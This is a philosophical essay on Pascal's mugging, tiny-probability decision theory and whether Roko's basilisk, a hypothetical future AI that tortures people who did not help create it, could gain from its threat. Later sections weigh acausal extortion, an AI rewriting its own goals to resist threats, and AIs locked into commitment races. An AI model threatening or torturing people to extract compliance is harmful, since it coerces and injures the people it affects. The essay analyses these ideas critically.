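In Yudkowsky's (2007) *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is already a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high.

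In Bostrom's version, a 2009 dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to bring Pascal twice the money tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Because Pascal decides by expected value, he eventually gives up the wallet for a tiny chance of a quintillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill strangers, Bostrom's promises his victim happiness, and Roko's AI threatens its target with torture. All three arguments multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm or benefit.

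The natural reply is that bigger claims are less likely to be true, but Yudkowsky worried that the probability might not fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more probable. It halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A threat of a googolplex years of torture (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) takes fewer words than a threat of 12 years, seven months and three days. Adding another arrow to the mugger's number lengthens its description by only a few bits, but the new number is so large that the old one is negligible by comparison.

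By this standard, Bostrom's mugger named too small a number. In a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky was willing to put the chance of a random person having such powers below one in 10¹⁸. Even 10¹⁰⁰ might not be enough, since any hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits to describe starts with a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰. A googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) would be enough, because the mugger's story can't plausibly take 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe. An AI confined to the known universe could not carry out a threat on that scale, but its target could not be certain what the limits were, and even the slightest doubt would bring the larger numbers back into the calculation.

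The problem arises even without a mugger. Crossing the road might conceivably affect 3↑↑↑3 people, and its expected value has to include that possibility. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the terms in the sum keep growing and the total never converges. Some readers answered that the possibilities cancel out, because the mugger might just as easily kill all those people if he got the money. Yudkowsky replied that they would not cancel exactly, and that with stakes this large even the smallest imbalance would determine the decision. He wondered what would happen if a philosopher tried the mugging, as a joke, on an AI that reasoned this way.

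### From one year of torture to 10²⁷⁵⁰ years

It is tempting to conclude that expected value simply fails in extreme cases. But another argument leads to much the same place without any multiplying of values by probabilities. Suppose you face one year of torture for certain. A 99% chance of ten years, with no torture otherwise, seems worse. A 98.01% chance of 100 years seems worse again. Each step cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and makes the torture ten times as long:

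| Steps | Probability of torture | Length of torture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 year |
| 1 | 99% | 10 years |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 years |
| 69 | about 50% | 10⁶⁹ years |
| 459 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁵⁹ years |
| 2,750 | just under one in a trillion | 10²⁷⁵⁰ years |

If every step makes things worse, the last row is worse than the first. You should then accept a year of torture to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of the torture in the last row, even though you would almost certainly have escaped torture by taking the risk. The same conclusion follows from expected value once the torture in the last row lasts more than about a trillion years. The table uses much longer periods because each step has to be convincing to people who don't accept expected value.

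*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) raises this problem with years of happy life instead of torture. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one for 100 years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

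Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such risks has at least one of three unattractive features. The first is fanaticism, which they call recklessness, where an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better or worse can outweigh any sure outcome. The second is timidity, where at some point a slight cut in the probability of torture makes up for any increase in its length. The third is that "worse than" does not carry over from one step to the next, so that each row of the table is worse than the one above it but the last is not worse than the first.

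Few people are comfortable with that last option. Someone who held this view and faced the bottom row would pay a penny to move up one row, then another penny to move up again, until she faced a certain year of torture. If she thought the bottom row was better than that, she would then pay to return to it.

Timidity sounds less sensible once one has to choose which step to reject. An argument from Beckstead and Thomas, which also works for torture, makes that choice harder. It starts again with one certain year of torture. The first change replaces this with a 99% chance of ten years and a 1% chance of 364 days, which is obviously worse because it almost certainly adds nine years and at best saves a day. The second change makes it a 99% chance of 100 years and a 1% chance of 363 days. After 365 such changes, there is a 99% chance of 10³⁶⁵ years and a 1% chance of no torture. Anyone who thinks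 each change makes things worse has to agree that a long enough torture can outweigh that 1% chance of escape. The same method works at lower probabilities.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might let minds live on indefinitely, as Dyson hoped. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's own intuition is that the donor should save the life, but he thinks that every theory that agrees has worse implications in other cases.

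He concedes that someone could reject a step in the sequence and not be troubled by it, so he adds a dilemma, which can be applied to torture. Suppose a woman would rather take a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture, however long, than a certain year of it. She might still accept one second of certain torture to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁷⁵⁰ years. A year has about 32 million seconds, so if both tortures became 32 million times as long, she would switch to the gamble, although the probabilities and the ratio between their lengths had stayed the same.

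Or perhaps she would take the gamble even to avoid one second of torture. Wilkinson shows that she must then be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. For some two probabilities, as close together as you like, she must hold that no amount of torture at the lower one is worse than any amount, however brief, at the higher one. She might have to say, for example, that a 30% chance of 10²⁷⁵⁰ years of torture is no worse than a 30.0001% chance of one second.

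The dilemma is convincing if every second of torture is equally bad. Wilkinson assumes that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, with no upper limit. He uses examples with many lives because some people think a single life can contribute only so much. Someone who thinks each additional year of torture is less bad than the one before has a reason to treat seconds and years differently.

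Fanaticism has serious costs of its own. Imagine a torturer who tosses a coin until it lands heads. The sentence is two years if that happens on the first toss, four years on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The expected sentence is

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. A person who goes by expected years of torture would therefore choose a billion years for certain over playing this game, even though half the time the game would give her two years. Whatever sentence the game produced would also be finite, so the game is worse than every one of its own possible results. Beckstead and Thomas show that all fanatical theories run into games like this, unless they reject an even more obvious principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Fanatical theories also end up giving infinite harms priority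 over all finite ones.

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions of fanaticism's opponents also lead to trouble, because when fully generalized they conflict with three very plausible principles. The first forbids circular rankings, the second is a weak version of the principle about options that turn out at least as well, and the third holds that for every outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. The debate has continued in *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's defense and, in its January 2025 issue, Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

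### Is there a limit to how bad torture can be?

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that value is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *t* years of torture have a disvalue of

1,000 × *t* / (1,000 + *t*)

One year of torture then has a disvalue of about 1, a thousand years have a disvalue of 500, and no length of torture reaches 1,000. Someone who accepted this formula would never accept a year of torture to avoid a risk smaller than about one in a thousand, whatever the mugger threatened. She would reject the sequence's sixth step, because she would prefer a 94.1% chance of a million years to a 95.1% chance of 100,000 years.

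That preference is hard to defend. Even less plausibly, the formula implies that once a victim has suffered for a million years, the next billion years are slightly less bad than her first year was. Bounded value implies that the billionth year counts for almost nothing even if it hurts exactly as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of this, since further years of a bad life "do not seem to diminish in their badness".

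They also show that bounded value leads to strange attitudes to risk. Their example uses happy years, but the same problem arises with torture. By the formula, extending ten billion years of torture to 10⁸⁰ years is about as bad as adding 53 minutes of torture to an otherwise painless life. A victim might have to choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her ten billion years of torture on heads and one hour on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads and none on tails. The formula implies that she should choose the second, accepting an even chance of a vastly longer torture to avoid an even chance of one hour.

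It also matters whose suffering the limit applies to. If it applies to all the suffering in the universe, the importance of preventing torture tomorrow depends on how much people suffered in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson calls a similar complaint the Egyptology Objection, after an old argument in population ethics, and defends it against more recent criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023). Beckstead and Thomas add that small probabilities can still dominate when value is bounded. If the past had been so terrible that the universe was already close to the limit, stopping a billion tortures would matter mainly because of the slim chance that historians were wrong about the past.

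A separate limit for each person avoids the problem with Egypt. It would also fit Roko's threat, which is aimed at one donor at a time. But an AI could get around the limit by torturing more people. If the suffering of different copies adds up, three million copies of Dave could suffer three million times the limit.

Even a limit on how much harm to each person can count would not have helped Roko's original readers much. If giving everything is again as bad for a donor as one month of torture, then at Roko's later figure of 1 in 500, a threat of more than about 42 years of torture outweighs the donation. The limit would defeat the threat only if it were set at or below the harm of those 42 years. Bounded value can defend against one-in-a-trillion threats, but anyone who believed Roko's own figures would need a different defense.

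### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this view and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a 1714 letter. With a threshold of one in a million, a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture would be ignored, however long the torture lasted.

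The simplest form of the view, which ignores any outcome below a certain probability, fails badly because any risk can be divided into outcomes that unlikely. Suppose a torturer draws one of ten million tickets, numbered from one to ten million, and tortures his victim for that number of days. Each length of torture has a probability of one in ten million, so a victim who ignored every outcome less likely than one in a million would ignore all of them, although she was certain to be tortured. If she counted them all as a single outcome, "torture", she would not ignore it.

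Beckstead and Thomas suggest repairing this by ranking the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the extremes at either end, whose combined probability is below the threshold. The extremes can still break ties. The victim would then disregard the nine shortest and nine longest sentences and worry about the rest, which is much more reasonable.

But the repair doesn't remove the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a 0.99-in-a-million chance of 10⁸⁰ years of torture counts as no worse than a 1.01-in-a-million chance of one second. Someone who put the threat's probability at 1.01 in a million would be as vulnerable to larger and larger numbers as any fanatic, and the mugger would only have to raise a person's estimate by about 2% to move it from 0.99 to 1.01 in a million.

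The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities, because people can't calculate with perfect precision and any practical rule must allow for small errors. If we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he reasons, we should also be allowed to ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let us ignore slightly larger probabilities, and then slightly larger ones, until we could ignore everything.

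Monton's argument is better. Choosing by expected value is a good policy over a very long series of gambles, because the gains and losses average out. But people live only once, and not for long, so nobody takes enough one-in-a-trillion gambles to be likely to win one. Wilkinson agrees that this looks like a good reason to reject fanaticism in decisions about one's own life. He resists it in ethics, because the state of the world depends on the choices of very many people. If eight billion people each ignored a separate one-in-two-million risk of torture, about 4,000 of them would be tortured.

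The basilisk is a threat to the target's own welfare, so it is the kind of case where Wilkinson finds Monton's argument most plausible. The reply about large numbers of people also works less well here than usual. Risks average out across many people only if they are roughly independent, and Roko's donors all face the same AI. If it exists and punishes, it punishes all those who held back, and otherwise none of them suffers, so the risk averages out no better across ten thousand donors than it does for one.

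### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to disbelieve the mugger in particular, which is that very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. If one person decides what happens to *N* people, someone picked at random from the group has only about a one in *N* chance of being that person. The probability that you have such power should therefore shrink in proportion to *N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If the mugger threatens ten times as many people, his threat becomes ten times less believable, so the expected harm stays the same.

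A very low starting probability causes problems when the mugger offers evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he promises to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When the other person refuses, he tears open the sky, which fills with blue fire and an image of himself at a keyboard. If she started by giving his claim a probability of one in a googolplex, she still has to refuse, because no evidence that fits into a human brain could raise that probability enough. She would also have to reject a simple and well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

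Yudkowsky considered a way to soften this. If the burning sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, seeing it raises the expected number of lives saved from about one to about a billion, so paying five dollars makes sense. He found this "a bit suspicious", because the person pays while remaining almost completely certain that the mugger is lying. If he saw the burning sky himself, he would admit that his original probability had been wrong. He still thought that combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty was the best available answer, though he described the problem as wide open.

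As Hanson stated it, the penalty does not cover one person tortured for a very long time, because it depends on the number of people affected. A donor whose choice determines whether an AI will torture her controls the fate of one person, which is ordinary. The penalty therefore gives her no more reason to doubt a threat of 10²⁷⁵⁰ years of torture than a threat of ten years.

One could count years instead. Yudkowsky does some of his own sums in centuries of life, so this is a small change. Suppose the donor will live for 80 years and then suffer for 10²⁷⁵⁰. A year picked at random from her life would almost certainly fall during the torture, when it was too late to decide anything. If she should think of the present as a random pick of this kind, the penalty limits her expected torture to about

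80 years × *p*

where *p* is the probability she gave the threat before applying the penalty. At one in a trillion, this is less than three thousandths of a second. At Roko's 1%, it is nearly ten months, which is still far worse than the one month of torture that matched the cost of giving. In effect, the penalty works like bounded value with a limit of 80 years, except that it changes what she believes instead of what she cares about.

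But she probably should not reason like this. Yudkowsky applies the penalty to humanity, which might have something like 10⁸⁰ centuries of life ahead of it. Only about 10¹¹ of those centuries belong to people living on Earth before superintelligence arrives, so being one of them would be extremely unlikely. Yet he thinks we can easily overcome these odds by looking around the room, since almost nobody else in that future would see anything similar.

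The donor can also use what she observes as evidence. If the threat is real, almost all of her life will be spent in agony, so the fact that she is not in agony now means she must be in the early part. She would need about 9,100 bits of evidence to overcome the penalty, and Yudkowsky estimates that our eyes send the brain far more than that, a megabit, every second. If she reasoned as he does about Earth, she would end up about as worried as she was before she applied the penalty.

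The penalty does apply to the threat from Armstrong's AI, but it doesn't reassure Dave. It makes him unlikely to be the one man who decides the copies' fate, and so likely to be a copy, which is what the AI is trying to convince him of.

### Could an AI make itself immune?

At least one paper has answered Yudkowsky's question about trying the mugging on an AI. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A stranger tells it that he controls our entire, infinitely large universe and will launch a campaign to eradicate paperclips unless the AI gives him a tiny amount of its resources. The AI would comply even if the probability that the threat is credible were only 10⁻¹².

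Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI might protect itself by rewriting its goals so that giving in to such threats no longer best serves them. Similarly, they propose that an AI facing ordinary blackmail could make giving in enormously unpleasant for itself and let everyone see the change, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. Only a clever enough AI would see the advantage of changing its goals, so this would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.

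Conditions that Miller and colleagues set out themselves limit the proposal. An AI will change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its current ones. Judged by those goals, a 10⁻¹² chance of losing an infinite number of paperclips is a disaster, and an AI that can no longer give in to the threat runs that risk just as surely as one that refuses. So the change makes sense only if it prevents enough threats to be worth the risk, much as a person might refuse to pay one mugger to discourage others. The AI would have to make the change before the threat, and the people who might threaten it would have to be able to see the change.

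If the AI took every improbable threat at face value, it might not dare to make itself immune to threats, because a stranger with vast powers might punish AIs that did so. The AI would also need to know what counts as giving in. Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define, and that it is not obvious how to distinguish it from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

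## Would an AI gain by making such a threat, and should anyone give in?

Once Roko's AI exists, torturing people can no longer bring in donations. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki, LessWrong users broadly rejected Roko's argument, and commenters objected that an AI in this position would see torturing people for their past decisions as a waste of resources.

If the AI follows causal decision theory, the objection is decisive, because the AI would torture nobody and anyone who can foresee this has no reason to give in to the threat.

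A causal reasoner might still become dangerous later. Soon after it was created, it could notice that people would obey it more readily if it always carried out its threats, and rewrite its code to make sure it did. But this would affect only what people did afterwards. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a LessWrong post that defends the threat, discusses a similar argument by a user called Tailcalled, that an AI would probably ignore acausal influence except where it affected the AI's own future. If so, people who held back in 2010 would be safe.

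The objection is much weaker against an AI that follows a logical decision theory, because it chooses as if its choice determines what accurate predictors foresaw. Such an AI might give something up for a benefit it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see the million dollars before she chooses. They think she should still leave the $1,000 behind, because a player who would take both boxes on seeing the million would almost never see it. For Roko's AI, its own existence corresponds to the million, and the resources it would use for torture correspond to the $1,000. If people's donations had depended on accurate predictions of its choice, it could have a reason to torture those who gave nothing.

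### When would the threat pay?

Suppose the AI cares only about its own goals, so the suffering it causes does not count against the threat. Let *b* be what one person's compliance is worth to it, and let *c* now be what it costs the AI to punish one person who refuses (not, as before, what giving in costs the target). Of the people who foresee the threat, a share *q* comply because of it and the rest refuse. A policy of punishing everyone who refuses then pays if

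*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

which is the same as *q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). If compliance is worth 100 and punishment costs 1, the break-even share is 1/101, or about 1%. With 1,000 people, the sums look like this:

| People who comply | Gain from compliance | Cost of punishing the rest | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 9 | 900 | 991 | −91 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 990 | +10 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 950 | +4,050 |

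When the AI loses this little by punishing someone, it can gain from the threat even if 99 out of 100 people refuse. One person's refusal also makes little difference. If one of the 50 people in the last row refuses instead of giving in, the AI's net gain falls from 4,050 to 3,949, and it still has reason to punish her along with the others. But if the AI threatens only one person and expects her to refuse, it expects to lose *c* and gain nothing.

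Punishment could take far fewer resources than in the table. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose a simulated copy needs no more than that, and a donation brings the AI into existence one second sooner. An AI that can collect all the Sun's light gains one extra second of it, which is enough energy to torture about 10¹⁶ people for 42 years each, more than a million times the world's population. Even if the donation brought the AI forward by only a millionth of a second, the extra energy would be enough to torture everybody on Earth for that long. So the objection that punishment wastes resources is weak on its own if the AI can count past donations as a gain.

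The energy needed for torture limits how long it can last. On the same assumptions, one second of sunlight would power about 6 × 10¹⁷ years of torture in total. Endless torture would need unlimited energy, so the AI could gain from the policy only if nobody refused. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the AI could save energy by punishing people only in some randomly chosen universes. But a donor who faces a tenth of the risk needs a punishment ten times as bad to keep her equally afraid, and the AI saves no energy if it makes the punishment worse by making it longer.

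The formula also leaves out people who respond to the threat by opposing the AI, as Roko did when he sided with the mob with pitchforks. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 comply. The AI gains 2,000 from them, loses 980 by punishing the rest, and ends up 1,020 ahead. If 11 of the 980 who refuse each set the AI back by 100, it loses 80 overall. An angry opponent can hurt the AI about as much as a frightened donor helps it, and torture is likely to produce many angry opponents.

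### Does the AI have to do it, or only seem likely to?

Some people might comply because they wrongly expect punishment, and they give the AI no reason to punish anybody. Let *q*₁ be the share who comply if the AI really is going to punish those who refuse, and *q*₀ the share who comply if it isn't. Punishment pays only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *b* > (1 − *q*₁) × *c*

Suppose 50 people in 1,000 read about the basilisk, panic and give away their money, and would have done the same even if the AI were never going to hurt anyone. The AI gains 5,000 units of value either way. Torturing the other 950 people would use up 950 units and gain it nothing, so the torture would be pointless even if it used up a billionth as much.

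Yudkowsky objected on Reddit in 2014 that an AI "would much prefer to have you believe that it is blackmailing you" and then not use any resources to carry out the threat. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. You do best if the other player cooperates because she expects you to do the same, and you then defect, which for Roko's AI means torturing nobody.

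A target could prevent this only by knowing the AI well enough to tell whether it would really carry out the torture. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail even if they tried. Two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might manage it, but he could not see why a human would make the effort. He had made a similar point in his angry 2010 reply to Roko, writing that distant superintelligences could have a motive to carry out blackmail only if people thought about them in sufficient detail. He added that he wasn't sure he knew enough detail himself.

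Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, agrees that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count. Acausal extortion is the use of acausal threats to make people comply. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to simulate an AI that might attempt it. A commenter asked why the AI would need to be so well understood, and suggested that torture might be worth the resources if it made people even slightly more likely to cooperate.

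The arithmetic partly supports the commenter. With *b* at 100, *c* at 1 and 5% of people complying, the AI gains by punishing if punishment accounts for just under one percentage point of that 5%. With the figures for the Sun, almost any effect on compliance would be enough, but there has to be some effect. People who fear the basilisk mostly got that fear from blog posts and news articles, which would have contained the same words whatever any future AI was going to do.

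*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* tries to show how a person could understand a superintelligence well enough for its threat to work. According to the post, most of the AI's mind has no bearing on whether it tortures anyone, so a person needs to understand only the part that makes this decision. That part would follow the argument for punishing people, which is short enough for a human to follow too. If the AI found a good reason to reject the argument, the human must have been wrong to think it sound.

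This is true, but it doesn't support the threat, because the human can't find out whether she was wrong. Bob could influence Alice before he existed because she had read his code. Someone who has read an argument about what an AI would have reason to do has not read the AI's code, and the AI may know of many considerations that never occurred to her. She can't tell whether the AI has discarded the argument, which is one obvious reason for it to do so.

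A commenter under the post suggested a better way to settle the matter, which is to write a program that reasons its way into giving in to acausal blackmail and then check whether each step is valid. Yudkowsky has said there are further obstacles to the basilisk that he won't discuss, in case somebody finds a way around them. That may be true, but nobody else can assess arguments he hasn't shared.

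Some people might also obey because obeying would be good news about what will happen to them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. The predictor then writes to the woman only if there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter, or if there are termites and she won't pay. Everybody who pays after getting this letter turns out to have no termites. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen, so the woman should pay. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. A donor who gives everything because she wants to be the kind of person the AI spares is making the same mistake, unless the AI's decision depends on hers.

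### Refusal as a policy

Even if an AI, or anyone else, could predict a person's response well enough to blackmail her, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should refuse. Their example, which they call mechanical blackmail, involves a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information in 24 hours unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would harm her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

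A causal reasoner who receives the blackmail letter pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends the letter. A logical reasoner instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. If she would pay, she will receive a letter and lose $1,000, but if she would refuse, the blackmailer will foresee that and not send one. She therefore refuses.

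*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contains an earlier version in which the victim is an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the AI's source code can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and the AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Here too, a causal reasoner pays, which makes it worth blackmailing.

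As in Newcomb's problem, causal reasoners would gladly bind themselves before the prediction, this time to refuse. The logical reasoner doesn't need to.

Refusal is harder to defend when the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse even with the letter in hand, knowing that the information will come out. They admit that this is an odd conclusion. If the chance of a mistake rose above 0.1%, they would pay. In general, their reasoner refuses as long as

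chance of the harm despite refusing < cost of paying / cost of the harm

In Soares and Fallenstein's case, with the AI's loss at exactly $150 million, the right-hand side is two thirds, so the AI should refuse even if the researcher is often wrong. For Roko's donor it is much smaller. If the AI threatens a little over 42 years of torture, about 500 times as bad as giving everything, she should refuse only if the chance of being tortured anyway is below about 1 in 500. If it threatens 83 billion years, the chance has to be below one in a trillion. A policy of refusal can make torture less likely by removing the AI's motive, but if any chance of torture remains, a severe enough threat still makes giving in the better choice.

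The blackmailers in these examples also have much more to lose than Roko's AI. In the mechanical case, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if her victim complies, and a refusal costs her $1,000,000. By the break-even formula, she needs to be about 99.9% sure that her victim will pay. The researcher needs to be 60% sure. An AI that loses only a hundredth as much by punishing someone as it gains from compliance needs to be only 1% sure, so it could gain by threatening many people who will probably refuse.

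If the AI could predict each person's response, it might spare those who would never give in, as the blackmailer does. But that would give everyone else a reason to become someone who never gives in. The AI might therefore prefer to punish all who refuse, much as a state imprisons criminals whom the threat of prison failed to deter. This would keep others obedient only if they could foresee it, so the objection that they know too little about the AI applies again.

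A person's refusal may also have more effect than a single refusal among 1,000 people. According to logical decision theory, her decision is also the decision of everyone whose reasoning is sufficiently like hers. Suppose 15 people in 1,000 would comply, and the AI gains 1,500 and loses 985. If ten of those 15 think alike and all refuse, it gains 500 and loses 995, so the policy makes a net loss.

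*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares the people who face the threat to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be safest if they all refused, but each is too afraid of torture to rely on the others. An important flaw in the comparison is that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the better choice whatever the other player does, but complying with the AI is not. If enough other people refuse, the AI has no reason to punish anyone, and a person who complies gives up her income for nothing. So people who expect each other to refuse have no reason to change their minds. The post nevertheless concludes that somebody who already worries about the basilisk should help to speed up AI. Anyone who takes this advice increases the share of people who comply, which is the only thing that could make the threat worthwhile.

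### What counts as a threat?

In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky proposed ignoring all attempts at blackmail but accepting acausal trades that leave both sides better off. Following that rule requires telling a threat from an offer, which philosophers have found surprisingly difficult.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions, on which P coerces Q into not doing something if and only if:

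1. P wants to keep Q from doing it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does it, P will bring about something that makes doing it worse for Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q doesn't do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Roko's AI does not meet the second condition, because it never tells anyone anything. By Nozick's account it would coerce no one, not even a donor who gave away everything out of fear. That seems too narrow, since she would have acted from the same fear as the victim of a spoken threat. Her case fits the other conditions well, and none of them requires the threatener to be able to carry out the threat. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, mentions that a successful bluff coerces people even if the bluffer could not have followed through. A successful bluff is also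 the outcome that uses the fewest of an AI's resources.

Threats and offers have the same logical form, in which P will do something if and only if Q does something else. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but a drug company could mean the same words as an offer. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare the proposal with a baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber's victim normally keeps both her wallet and her health, so the robber proposes to make her worse off than the baseline. A holiday salesman makes an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays and so are no worse off than the baseline if they refuse to pay.

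Nozick saw that the baseline could be ambiguous. Suppose a man who beats his slave every day offers to skip today's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, so he counted this as a threat. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer later argued that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and that it coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in.

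An AI could exploit the same ambiguity. If it routinely tortured everyone, it could describe its demand for money as an offer to spare the person who paid. Someone who refused only proposals that would leave her worse off than she expected would then have to consider paying.

David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island and also stops anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive because the worker would be better off if the employer weren't interfering. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) explains that Harry Frankfurt also objected to using the expected course of events as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative was a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's own contribution.

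When deciding whether to refuse, it helps to ask what the AI would do if it expected nobody ever to give in. Roko's AI would have no reason to torture anyone, so refusal takes away its motive. AM would torture people regardless. If AM, out of character, agreed to spare anyone who did it a favor, refusing on principle would not make it any kinder, and accepting might be sensible. An AI that tortured everyone only so that it could demand something in return for stopping would be making a threat, because it would have no reason to torture people if it expected nobody to give in. This would be true even if the torture had gone on for so long that everybody had come to expect it.

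### Who commits first?

A person who resolves never to give in may face an AI that has committed to punishing people who do so. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this could happen between agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation.

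Each of them therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Whether a commitment comes "first" depends on whether the agent making it has already learned about the other's commitment, not on clock time. Suppose someone decided in 2010, long before the AI existed, to ignore all acausal threats. If she had already worked out that the AI would punish people who made such decisions, the AI's commitment would come first in Kokotajlo's sense, and she would be back to choosing between giving in and being tortured. She is in a stronger position if she refuses before thinking very hard about what the AI might do, which fits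 Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail.

The AI would need to commit itself to punishing people before it found out how they had responded, because if it already knew that almost everyone had refused, it would see nothing to gain. But an AI that learns from human writing may well read about Roko's basilisk, and how few people obeyed it, long before it can commit itself to anything.

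People can't commit themselves as firmly as Kokotajlo's agents can. An AI might make a promise unbreakable by altering its code, while a human who resolves never to give in may still do so. This can be an advantage. A friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly that would have gone if she had been able to make any threat credible. When he first learned about updatelessness, the idea of following the policy one would have chosen before learning anything, he resolved to follow it from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

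Kokotajlo worries more about conflict between AIs. In his example, two AIs each think briefly about commitment races and then alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Their formulas for fair division differ slightly, so each regards some of the other's reasonable demands as bullying. If each formula gave its owner 55% of whatever they were sharing, the demands would total 110%. When the AIs meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. So even a policy of refusing threats can be disastrous if the two sides disagree about what a threat is.

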